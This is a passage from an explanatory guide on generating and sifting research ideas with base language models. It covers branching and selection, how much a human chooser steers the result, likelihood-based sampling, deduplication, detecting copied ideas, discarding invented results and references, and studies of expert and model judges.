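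Most research ideas may be nearly worthless and a few very good. If so, an exponential distribution may describe their quality better than a normal one. Under an exponential distribution, the best of ten ideas averages 1.93 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred averages 4.19. Large batches would then be much more worthwhile than under a normal distribution, provided the reader still pays attention to the later ideas.

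Choosing at every paragraph can be far more efficient than choosing among finished texts. Suppose a text has ten paragraphs whose qualities are independent and add up. Drawing eight whole texts and keeping the best gives a gain of 1.42 standard deviations of whole-text quality. Drawing eight versions of each paragraph in turn and keeping the best gives a gain of 4.5, because the researcher can combine the best paragraphs. Either way, the researcher reads eighty paragraphs.

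This description doesn't fit research notes very well. In the constructed example, nearly everything depended on what followed "You'd have to", and drawing eight versions of the next paragraph couldn't have fixed a poor idea. It's better to draw thirty or forty continuations at the sentence that introduces the method and only a few elsewhere. A paragraph that reads well can also lead to nothing useful, so it helps to keep two or three branches open until each includes an explanation of how its method works.

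### How much the chooser supplies

Every choice puts some of the researcher's own information into the text. Choosing one of eight branches supplies up to three bits, since $\log_2 8 = 3$, and doing so at ten points supplies up to thirty. There are more than a billion paths through such a tree. If $p(y)$ is the probability of a text $y$ in a single run with no selection, then

$$p(y \text{ is the chosen text}) \le 8^{10}\, p(y) \approx 1.07 \text{ billion} \times p(y).$$

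The "widely cited" label in the earlier example could make a text at most 17 times as likely, whereas choosing among continuations can produce in an afternoon a text that the model would otherwise write once in a billion runs.

Thirty bits are also enough to pick one item from a list of a billion. So a researcher with a favourite idea could steer the model to it just by choosing among continuations, and might sincerely believe that the model came up with it. janus reports being able to steer the text anywhere without writing a word. A good result from a heavily branched tree may therefore be due in large part to the person's choices.

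Thirty bits is an upper limit. If six of the eight branches make the same suggestion, choosing among those six hardly affects the idea, and neither does choosing a branch for its prose. The 2023 settings also offer fewer choices, with eight branches at three points and two at seven more, which gives at most 16 bits, or about 65,000 paths.

Typed words also supply information, often more than choices do. If the model would have written a phrase with probability $p$, typing it supplies $-\log_2 p$ bits. A phrase with a one-in-a-thousand chance supplies about ten bits, slightly more than choosing one of eight continuations three times. In the constructed example, typing "With a model that just means" probably contributed more to the forty-runs idea than the choice before it.

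This doesn't make the result less useful. Recognising a good idea among eight takes work, and a researcher who only wants something to test next month needn't care who deserves the credit. But it matters to anyone who claims that a base model can come up with research ideas, or who is deciding whether a less experienced colleague would get the same results.

### Keeping a record

The record should let others see the continuations the researcher chose from. The file that coloom exports is a good example. For each node, it stores the author, the token probabilities and some of the tokens the model could have produced instead. The tree in *First Cloth* has four nodes, one by a person, two by GPT-4's base model and one by Claude. Two earlier trees were lost because each new test run deleted the previous one, and only a few quoted lines survive. Saving only the chosen path also loses the alternatives.

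Loom saves its trees as files too, but some of what matters isn't in any tree. A useful record contains:

- the researcher's own ideas about the problem, written down and dated before the first continuation
- the frame, the model and the sampling settings
- every continuation, including the rejected ones
- a few words on why each choice was made
- every human edit as a separate node, however small

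With this record, the researcher can count how many of the continuations contained the idea at the point where it first appeared. Choosing a continuation with the idea supplied only $\log_2(8/6)$, or about 0.4 bits, at that point if six of eight contained it, and three bits if only one did. Earlier choices and edits may already have made the idea likely, so it's worth also drawing fifty continuations from the original frame without any steering.

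Another test is to give the frame to a colleague who hasn't heard the idea. If the colleague reaches the same idea, it probably came from the frame or the model. If the colleague reaches a different but equally good idea, the model may be producing decent material in several directions, with the chooser deciding which to follow.

### Letting a program choose

If a program can check the answers to a maths or programming problem, it can draw hundreds of attempts and keep those that pass, so nobody has to read them all. *Wider or Deeper?* describes a tree search that uses such outside feedback to decide, at every node, whether to draw a new attempt or refine an existing one. janus makes a similar decision by reading the continuations and judging them.

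Research ideas can't be checked automatically, so the more relevant methods use only the model's own probabilities. A simple version is to draw several continuations and keep the one the model ranks highest. Branwen reported that this improved results from GPT-3's base models a lot. He thought it wouldn't work with tuned models, because tuning distorts the probabilities needed for the ranking.

Karan and Du use a more elaborate version. They aim to sample each text $x$ in proportion to $p(x)^\alpha$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of the whole text and $\alpha = 4$ in their main experiments. This favours texts to which the model already assigns high probability. It differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the distribution for each token separately.

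To adapt an example from Karan and Du, suppose the first word A leads to one ending with a probability of 40 percent, and B leads to three endings with 20 percent each. With $\alpha = 2$, their method gives A a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and B a weight of $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$, so A is more likely. At the corresponding temperature of 0.5, A still gets 0.16 but B gets $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Compared with low temperature, Karan and Du's method therefore favors a word with one strong ending over a word with many mediocre ones.

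They can't compute these weights for every possible text, so they approximate:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program accepts the new version $x'$ in place of the old version $x$ with probability
$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x' \mid x)}\right\},$$
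where $q$ is the probability of proposing one version from the other.
4. After ten attempts at rewriting, the model adds the next block and the process repeats.

This is quite close to janus's procedure, except that likelihood replaces the human reader. On the maths problems it generated about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with a version trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems for comparison:

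| Method | Competition maths | Programming | Science questions | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% | 7.05 |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% | 5.29 |
| Karan and Du's method | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% | 8.59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% | 7.62 |

The first three tasks have checkable answers, although the method never uses them. The last task has no checkable answers and is scored by length-adjusted win rate against answers from GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge. The win rate rose from about 7 to 8.6 percent on 805 requests, which is weak support for using the method on open-ended work. One of the three models described as base, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, is a tuned model.

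The gains on maths haven't carried over to every test. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tried the method with Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from the AIME, a harder maths competition. On 30 problems from 2025, the method scored 13.75 percent, compared with 13.33 for always taking the most probable token and 9.58 for standard sampling. On 90 older problems, it scored 10.00 percent, the same as standard sampling and below the 11.11 for always taking the most probable token. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 percent, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 percent.

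Karan and Du also report that their method keeps the variety that reinforcement learning loses. Their evidence is that it solved more maths problems than the trained model when both had several attempts at each. But solving a problem in one of sixteen attempts doesn't show that the attempts used different ideas. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, a variant that rewrote only at selected positions solved 29 of 120 problems with sixteen attempts at each, while ordinary sampling solved 36.

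Favoring likely text is a serious drawback when generating research ideas. If one idea is a tenth as probable as another, raising the probabilities to the fourth power makes it one ten-thousandth as probable. The method might help a base model work out the details of an idea somebody has already chosen, but it would probably produce few unusual ideas.

Two later papers refine the method in a way that could also help someone branching by hand. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title, rewrites from points where the model is most uncertain about the next token, because those are likely to be real decisions. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) also concentrates its rewriting on these points and skips blocks where the model is confident. Someone whose tool shows token probabilities can look for the same points and branch there, but they still have to check what the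 uncertainty is about, since a base model may be as uncertain about the name of the bakery as about the method.

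## Removing repeats, copied work and invented evidence

Fifty or a hundred continuations are far more than anyone wants to read closely. Many of them will be broken, repetitive, already published or made up, and a researcher can remove most of these before asking whether the ideas are any good. The steps, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, are:

1. Drop text that is broken or off topic. This takes a few seconds per continuation and catches those that loop, turn into a press release or never propose anything.
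2. Reduce each remaining continuation to a one-sentence claim in plain words, leaving out any name the text coins for its method.
3. Group the claims that mean nearly the same thing, using an embedding model, then read the groups and keep the best-developed version from each.
4. Search for earlier work on each idea that is left.
5. Check every reference and factual claim in the original continuation.

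Suppose there are 60 continuations and a proper literature search for each takes half an hour. Searching for all of them would take 30 hours. If the first three steps leave 19 ideas, the searches would take nine and a half hours.

Let $c$ be the minutes a check takes per idea and $r$ the share of ideas it removes. If the checks are independent, running them in increasing order of $c/r$ takes the least total time. So a one-minute check that removes 1 percent of ideas (a ratio of 100) should come after a half-hour search that removes a third (a ratio of 90). Writing one-sentence claims removes no ideas, but it should still come before the grouping, which works badly without them.

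### How many ideas are repeats

The best-known count of repeated ideas comes from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tuned model, wrote 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics. The prompt listed the titles of the earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them. The researchers compared the ideas using a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and counted an idea as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any earlier idea on the topic was above 0.8. About 200 of the 4,000, or 5 percent, were not duplicates.

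That percentage depends heavily on the size of the pool, because the number of distinct ideas levelled off as the model wrote more. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) ran the same code but generated only 500 ideas per topic, of which 138 (28 percent) were distinct. Their topics were different, but a rough comparison suggests that the larger run's other 3,500 ideas added only about 62 distinct ones, or one in 56.

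Newer figures look much better. In *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies*, Chen and Zhang (2026) report that 68 percent of ideas were unique with the same method, 87 percent with a system called NOVA, and 90 percent with their own system, in which several model agents search the literature and criticise ideas. They used the same embedding model and threshold. But the first two figures come from pools of 75 ideas, apparently spread over five starting papers, so they are weak evidence of how many ideas would be unique among thousands of samples on one topic.

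The two studies also count differently. With $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of ideas $i$ and $j$, the shares of unique ideas are

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\Bigl[\max_{j<i} s_{ij} \le 0.8\Bigr] \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\Bigl[\max_{j\neq i} s_{ij} < 0.8\Bigr].$$

The first, from the 4,000-idea study, keeps the earliest idea in each set of repeats, while the second, from Chen and Zhang, drops the whole set. If two ideas out of ten are the same, the first keeps 90 percent of the ideas and the second keeps 80 percent.

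These counts all come from tuned models, and base models would probably repeat themselves less. But if the last sentence of a document frame contains a strong hint, half of the continuations could easily contain the same idea.

### What the threshold does to the count

The researchers who generated the 4,000 ideas chose a threshold of 0.8 after looking at examples. They print three pairs of ideas about measuring a model's uncertainty. The columns on the right show whether each pair would count as one idea at three thresholds.

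| Pair | Similarity | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Precision Boundary Probing; Contextual Confidence Oscillation | 0.70 | no | no | no |
| Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting; Quantum Superposition Prompting | 0.77 | yes | no | no |
| Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition; Semantic Fractal Decomposition | 0.81 | yes | yes | no |

Based on these pairs alone, the six ideas count as four, five or six depending on the threshold. The two "quantum" ideas both have the model consider several answers at once and measure their spread, so most readers would probably call them the same idea, but at a threshold of 0.8 they count as two. The ideas in the first pair are different, since one adjusts the precision of a confidence interval and the other asks for the model's confidence at several points in its reasoning.

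Moving the threshold can't fix every mistake. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives two examples from ideas for fitness products. Two people's suggestions to eat fruit every day had a similarity of only 0.37 because the wording differed. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, both from a tuned model, had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions mention sensors, tracking and an app. Any threshold low enough to merge the fruit suggestions would also merge the kettlebell with the jump rope.

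Repeated ideas are especially hard to spot in a base model's output, because the model may put the same idea in a diary entry one time and a formal abstract the next. Rewriting both as plain one-sentence claims removes most of the difference in style. Leaving the research problem out of these sentences also helps, because otherwise they would all share the same words and look more alike than they are.

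A chain of similar ideas can also put two different ideas in the same group. If A has a similarity of 0.8 to B, and B has 0.8 to C, the similarity of A and C can be as low as $2 \times 0.8^2 - 1 = 0.28$. A rule that compares each idea with all earlier ones, including rejected ones, can therefore keep A, reject B as a repeat of A, and then reject C as a repeat of B, even if C is quite different from A. With fifty claims, a researcher can avoid this by reading each group. To set the threshold, they can sort the pairs by similarity and read down from the top until the two claims in a pair no longer express the same idea.

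Removing near-duplicates still leaves ideas of the same general kind. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* found that models' ideas covered a substantially narrower range of types than human ideas based on the same earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi found that the titles of deduplicated proposals were on average 0.76 times as spread out as the titles of human papers on the same topics. Nineteen distinct claims may all combine two existing methods, so it helps to record each claim's type before concluding that the batch covers the subject.

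### Copied ideas

An idea that appears only once in the batch may still come from a published paper. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts in natural language processing to check 50 documents by tuned models for such copying. Thirty-six were new proposals generated with the code described above. The other 14 were examples that developers had chosen to publish, four from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* and ten from an automated system called The AI Scientist.

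The experts had to presume that each document was plagiarised and search for its source, rather than rate its novelty. They scored the overlap from 1, completely original, to 5, where every part of the method matches one or two earlier papers. A score of 4 meant that a significant portion of the method mixed two or three earlier works. When an expert gave a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed.

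The authors confirmed a 4 or 5 for 24 percent of the documents. The share was 36 percent when it included cases where the authors couldn't be reached. The experts rated only two of the 50 documents completely original.

One of the confirmed cases, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", matched a 2023 paper step by step but renamed the steps. The paper's weighted adjacency matrix, for example, became a "resonance graph". Reviewers in the earlier study had read this proposal without noticing the match, though nobody had asked them to look for a source.

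People who search for plagiarism are more inclined to find it, and in four cases the source's authors lowered the score by two points or more. Gupta and Pruthi also included no human proposals, so it isn't clear how much worse the models were than people. The earlier study had removed one of its 50 human proposals for paraphrasing an existing abstract, but nobody had checked the others with the same suspicion.

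By the confirmed scores, 5 of the 14 published examples were copied, compared with 7 of the 36 new proposals. These numbers are too small to establish a difference, but copied ideas could well be more common among the most impressive outputs, because somebody has already worked them out.

### Why automatic checks miss copies

To test automatic detectors, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers. They then gave two tuned models three ways of recognising the copies. These are the percentages each model caught:

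| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8 | 89.0 |
| The proposal and a search of Semantic Scholar, a database of papers | 51.3 | 68.5 |
| The proposal only | 1.3 | 32.7 |

Finding the source is therefore harder than comparing it with the proposal. Assuming the models judged a source equally well however they got it, Claude's searches found the right paper about 58 percent of the time and GPT-4o's about 77 percent. OpenScholar, a literature search system, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 copies they received. Every document in the test was a copy, so the test could not measure false alarms.

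Real cases are probably harder, because an idea may borrow from several papers at once. The code for generating proposals already compared each one with the ten most relevant papers it could find. This check and a feasibility check together removed only about 1 percent of the proposals.

Chen and Zhang's measure errs in the other direction. An idea counts as novel only if its similarity to every retrieved abstract is below 0.5, but a similarity of 0.5 may reflect little more than a shared subject. Only 7 percent of ideas generated with the same method passed. The share of unoriginal ideas from essentially one method is therefore about 1 percent, 24 to 36 percent or 93 percent, depending on who or what checks them. The experts' figure is the most believable because other people can look up the papers they named.

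Ideas can also look new when they are compared with only a few papers. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* used a model to score each idea's novelty against the eight papers in the prompt that produced it, and to score a smaller set of ideas against papers from a web search. Newer versions of three of the four model families scored higher against the prompt papers. No family's scores changed significantly against the web search papers, but that comparison used far fewer ideas and could have missed a small change.

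Writing the prompt as a document can lead to the same mistake. The background section lists approaches that have failed, so the model's continuation will usually suggest something different from those, even if the idea is already in a paper the researcher forgot to include.

The web-search prompt from the same study is a useful template for searching by hand. It calls for a record of the queries and up to three rounds of searches covering the central question, the mechanism and close technical synonyms. Changing the dataset, the model or the prompt wording alone doesn't normally count as novel. The prompt also includes a question about how well the search covered the subject, since an unsuccessful search may only mean that the researcher used the wrong words.

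It's better to record the closest paper and how the idea differs from it than to give the idea a novelty score. When three doctoral students scored the novelty of 20 ideas against papers from a web search, the average correlation between their scores was only 0.14.

### Tracing text to the training data

With some open models, it's possible to search the text the model learned from. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for three tuned models in the OLMo family, whose training data is public. For one of them, that means 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works as follows:

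1. It finds the longest runs of tokens in the output that also appear word for word in the training data. The index is sorted alphabetically, so looking up a phrase is a bit like using a dictionary.
2. It keeps the runs least likely to occur by chance. For a run of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_m$, the measure is the product of their overall frequencies, $p(w_1) \cdots p(w_m)$. It keeps one run for every 20 tokens of output.
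3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each run and ranks them by relevance to the whole output.

By this measure, a short technical phrase can count for more than a long ordinary one. Multiplying the frequencies of six tokens that each have a frequency of one in a hundred gives $10^{-12}$, while three tokens at one in a million give $10^{-18}$. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response. In one published example, a phrase in a Tolkien-style story matches a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

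The base versions of these models learned from the same pretraining text, so the method should also work on their continuations. It could be particularly useful there because base models sometimes recite memorised passages, as GPT-3 did at a temperature of zero.

The tool finds only exact wording, however. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it was much worse than a competing method at ranking the true source first, because each new name interrupts the match and leaves fragments that many documents share. Calling an adjacency matrix a "resonance graph" would have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues also warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output or supports it.

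Another reason tracing can't replace a literature search is that the model may produce a published idea even if the paper was in neither its training data nor its prompt. That idea is no more useful than a copied one to someone choosing a project.

### Invented results and references

Framing a prompt as a future paper tends to produce made-up results. Real papers that announce a new test nearly always go on to give a sample size, a score and a comparison with an earlier method, so the model fills these in with plausible numbers.

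The model produces references in much the same way, combining a surname common in the field, a recent year and a plausible title, whether or not such a paper exists. Gupta and Pruthi cite a finding by Asai and colleagues that 78 to 90 percent of the papers that language models cite without a search tool don't exist. Even at 78 percent, three references would all be real only about 1 percent of the time if the errors were independent. Newer models may do better. When Gupta and Pruthi asked for proposals with citations, the models mostly named a few well-known papers, so a real reference may still not be the relevant one.

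A success reported in a model's output is almost no evidence that the idea would work. Published papers mostly report successes, so a model's continuation of one usually will too, even if the idea is unsound. Suppose its output includes a reported success for 95 percent of sound ideas and 90 percent of unsound ones. A reported success then raises the probability that an idea is sound from 10 percent to only about 10.5 percent. To get a real result, somebody has to run the test, as Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers do in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*.

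The working rule is to keep the hypothesis and the proposed test, discard all reported results, and verify each reference before relying on it. The results should be removed before anyone rates the idea, because an impressive number can influence even a reader who knows it's invented. Invented personal experience in simulated comments should be removed for the same reason.

Some details are harder to classify. A named dataset is part of the proposed test, but naming it also implies that it exists, and it may not. If the hypothesis depends on an invented observation, the first thing to test is whether the observation is true. An invented reference can still be a useful search query, since somebody may have published similar work under another title.

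### One output through all five steps

This example is constructed, including the search results. The prompt is the future-paper frame about written reasoning, without its sentence about comparing many runs. It ends "If the written reasoning determines the answer, then", and one of 60 continuations reads:

> The answer should follow the reasoning even when the reasoning belongs to another question. In a test we call Orphan Grafting, we wrote a twin for each of 640 arithmetic problems, changing one number, then gave the model the original problem with the twin's reasoning. The test exposed unused reasoning in 29% of cases, compared with 12% for truncation (Halloran and Petrova, 2026). It works because models seldom reread the question once they start to reason (Marsh et al., 2025).

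1. The text is coherent and proposes a test, so it stays. Of the other 59 continuations, 14 go, mostly because they never get to a method.
2. The claim becomes "Give the model reasoning from a slightly different question and see which question's answer it gives." The name "Orphan Grafting" goes, since no earlier paper would use it.
3. The claim has a similarity of 0.84 to "Swap in the reasoning for an altered problem and check which answer comes out", which is the same idea. It has a similarity of 0.78 to "Change a number in the model's reasoning and see if the error reaches the answer", which is a different test. A threshold of 0.8 separates them correctly, but at 0.75 the idea would have disappeared into a group about planted errors. The 46 claims form 19 groups.
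4. The researcher searches for "mismatched reasoning", "reasoning from another question" and two similar phrases. The closest result is a test with planted errors. The new idea differs because the twin's reasoning is correct for the twin, so the model can't reject it just by finding a mistake in the arithmetic. The researcher writes "not found in four searches", not "new".
5. Neither reference exists. The 640 problems and both percentages go. The claim credited to Marsh matters more, because a model that does reread the question might notice the wrong number and correct it. The researcher keeps this as an open question.

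What remains is a short note:

> The hypothesis is that if a model's written reasoning determines its answer, the model will give the answer that the reasoning supports, even when the reasoning belongs to a slightly different question. To test this, we pair each problem with a twin that differs in one number, give the model the original problem and the twin's reasoning, and record which answer it gives. We don't know whether the model detects the mismatch. If it does, it may give the original problem's answer after reading the reasoning carefully, and the test would wrongly count the reasoning as unused. The closest work we found uses tests that plant an error in the model's own reasoning.

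## Judging which remaining ideas deserve work

In the constructed example, the five steps reduced 60 continuations to 19 ideas. Testing all 19 properly could take a year, so the researcher still has to choose. They can trust their own judgement, ask a panel of colleagues, ask a model, or run a small experiment on each idea first. Nearly every study of these methods used ideas written by people or tuned models rather than base models.

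### How experts rate untested ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, 79 specialists in natural language processing reviewed ideas without knowing who or what had written them. Human experts wrote 49 of the ideas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest, and the study took two sets of 49 from its output, one that the model had ranked highest and one that a researcher running the study had picked. Each idea got two to four reviews, and each review took about half an hour. These are the average scores out of ten:

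| | Human ideas | AI ideas, model's choice | AI ideas, researcher's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher on novelty than the human ideas in every statistical test. The human ideas probably weren't the experts' best, since most of the experts came up with theirs on the spot, and the experts on average ranked their submissions in the top 43 percent of their past ideas.

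The researcher and the model agreed on only 17 of their 49 choices, and the reviewers rated the researcher's set half a point higher overall. This mildly supports having an informed person choose, but only one person did the choosing, and the study tested each AI set against the human ideas, not against the other AI set.

The reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. The study randomly split them in half, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half's scores put the same ideas on the same side. The two halves matched 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The same measure gave 71.9 percent for reviews of finished papers about language models at the ICLR conference.

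The best model judge matched the reviewers 53.3 percent of the time. In an earlier check, the same judge was given one accepted and one rejected ICLR submission and picked the accepted one 71.4 percent of the time. Both submissions were formatted as proposals, but perhaps a proposal based on a finished paper still shows signs of what worked.

Reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement but only 0.10 with feasibility, so an overall score is a poor guide to whether a project is practical.

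### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

For the follow-up, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea from their preferred topics. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could change experimental details but not the central method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

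| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but with 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance.

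Luck may also explain some of the fall. The 24 AI ideas started with an average of 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the earlier study, while the 19 human ideas started slightly below their group's average. If the first ratings were pure noise, that imbalance would produce about 0.75 points of the 1.83-point difference between the two falls, leaving more than a point.

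For choosing among ideas, it matters more whether the highly rated ones turned out best. For the AI ideas, the correlation between overall scores before and after was −0.09, and for excitement it was −0.32. For the human ideas, the figures were 0.16 and 0.21. With 24 ideas, a correlation has to exceed about 0.4 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance, so none of these shows a relationship. The later scores were also opinions, which would partly hide any real relationship. Still, the study gives no evidence that experts reading a proposal do even as well as the weakest judge in the earlier calculation of selection gains, whose correlation with true quality was 0.3.

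Many reviewers had rated the untested ideas as if they would work. One wrote that a project would make a solid paper "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Once there were results, reviewers also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and poor generalisation. It may help to ask raters whether they would still learn anything from the experiment if the method did no better than the simplest alternative.

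All the ideas were new ways to prompt language models. Ratings might be more reliable in a field where experts have a stronger theory of what works.

### TASTE and judgements about AI safety

Anthropic has a benchmark closer to the subject that most users of document frames work on. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, measured how well models predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. They built it as follows:

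1. They collected 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6, a tuned model, read them and wrote questions that could have prompted them. After additions and cuts by hand, 45 questions remained.
2. The same model wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Several rounds of filtering, mostly by models, left three per question, or 135 in total.
3. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. Four of them rated each question's proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
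4. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs.

Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time. Discussion by itself didn't help, as agreement across all levels of confidence was 49 percent afterwards. But agreement was 68 percent for judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, and 77 percent on the final 92 pairs. The most useful step for a small panel may therefore be to ask members which of their judgements they are strongly confident in, and to ignore the rest.

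In the transcripts, 17 percent of disagreements came from someone misreading the proposal, 23 percent from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21 percent from giving different weights to importance, novelty and tractability. More discussion can fix a misreading, but a disagreement about whether a technique generalises is a good reason to run an experiment.

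The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the preferred answer on 60 percent of pairs. The other 18 models scored within the range expected from guessing. Some of Fable 5's lead could be luck, because it was the best of 19 models on only 92 pairs, although its score also rose from 48 to 60 percent when it had more computation for reasoning. One researcher supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the pairs, so a model could lose points for choices that are reasonable under different priorities.

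Baig and colleagues found two faults in model judges that a researcher can partly correct. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so it's worth asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question. On 18 pairs written for the same question, hiding the question improved accuracy by 17 points. For ideas from a document frame, this suggests giving the judge the cleaned-up idea without the frame. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* cites research which found that model reviewers give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty.

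### Models that forecast experiments

Researchers' preferences may be a poor target if they don't predict results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could predict which of two published methods scored better on most of a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1, already a tuned model, on 6,000 past pairs and let it search the literature. It was right on 77 percent of 1,585 new pairs, each including at least one method published after the model's knowledge cutoff.

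Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 percent. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than chance, but they asked about each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so a model that guessed at random each time would score 25 percent. GPT-4.1 may have had some skill even without the training, with its sensitivity to order lowering its score.

Twenty-five experts also judged 45 of the pairs, with five voting on each. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent) and the trained system on 29 (64.4 percent), a gap too small to settle which is better. The experts often chose the more mathematically complex method when it was the worse one, and a reader sifting a base model's output could easily do the same.

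On average, an expert agreed with the majority of the panel 75.1 percent of the time. This is only about 6 percentage points above chance, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, and five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 68.75 percent of the time. Taking the majority vote improves accuracy only if the experts do better than guessing. If five independent experts are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right 68 percent of the time, but if all five are guessing, their majority is right only 50 percent of the time.

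A forecaster may not need to be very large. A follow-up paper, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), describes 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 benchmark leaderboards and reports that models with 8 billion parameters beat frontier models after training on this kind of data. Both studies cover only methods that can be compared by a numerical score. Wen and colleagues' system was also less accurate on unpublished projects, at 63.6 percent.

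### Scoring by likelihood

A base model can act as a judge without answering any questions. The researcher writes two versions of a text that differ only in the result, and software reads off the probability the model assigns to each. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text $y$ with $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right).$$

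Lower perplexity means the model assigns the text a higher average probability per token. For the twin-problem idea, one version of an abstract could report that models usually gave the answer the twin's reasoning supported, and another that they usually gave the answer to the original problem. If both versions have 150 tokens and their perplexities are 8.0 and 8.2, the model assigns the first a probability about 41 times as high, since $(8.2/8.0)^{150} \approx 41$.

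The 41 to 1 ratio isn't the odds that the first result is true, because an awkward phrase could produce the same difference. The wording of the two results therefore has to match as closely as possible, and it's sensible to try several phrasings. The researcher also needs access to token probabilities, which in practice usually means downloading the model.

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested this method in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, using a benchmark called BrainBench. They took 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and had experts write a version of each that changed the result, for example by reversing an effect, but kept the background and methods the same. Fifteen models chose the real abstract 81.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 63.4 percent for 171 neuroscientists. The neuroscientists' accuracy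 rose to 66.2 percent in the cases where they rated their own expertise highest.

Across six comparisons, base models did better than their tuned versions by roughly two to four percentage points. This is one of the few direct tests on a scientific task, but every model had to judge between two abstracts by perplexity, which suits a model trained only to predict text. A tuned model that could reason about the abstracts before answering might do better.

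Luo and colleagues tested whether the models were simply recognising edited prose by showing them only the passages that differed. Accuracy dropped sharply, so the models were also using the background and methods. But they needn't have reasoned from method to result as a scientist would. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on backwards text also did very well on BrainBench, and concludes that such models are general pattern learners.

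The models were also right more often when the gap between the two perplexities was large. A researcher can check whether this holds in their own field by taking 50 results published after the model's training data ends, writing a false version of each, and counting how often the model gives the real one lower perplexity.

### Why a probable result may not be a valuable one

Likelihood scoring compares possible results of one experiment, but it can't rank different experiments, because it favours familiar ideas. Karan and Du's sampling method also favours them.

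Even a perfect forecast wouldn't settle which experiment to run. If a result has probability $p$, the average information from finding out whether it occurs is

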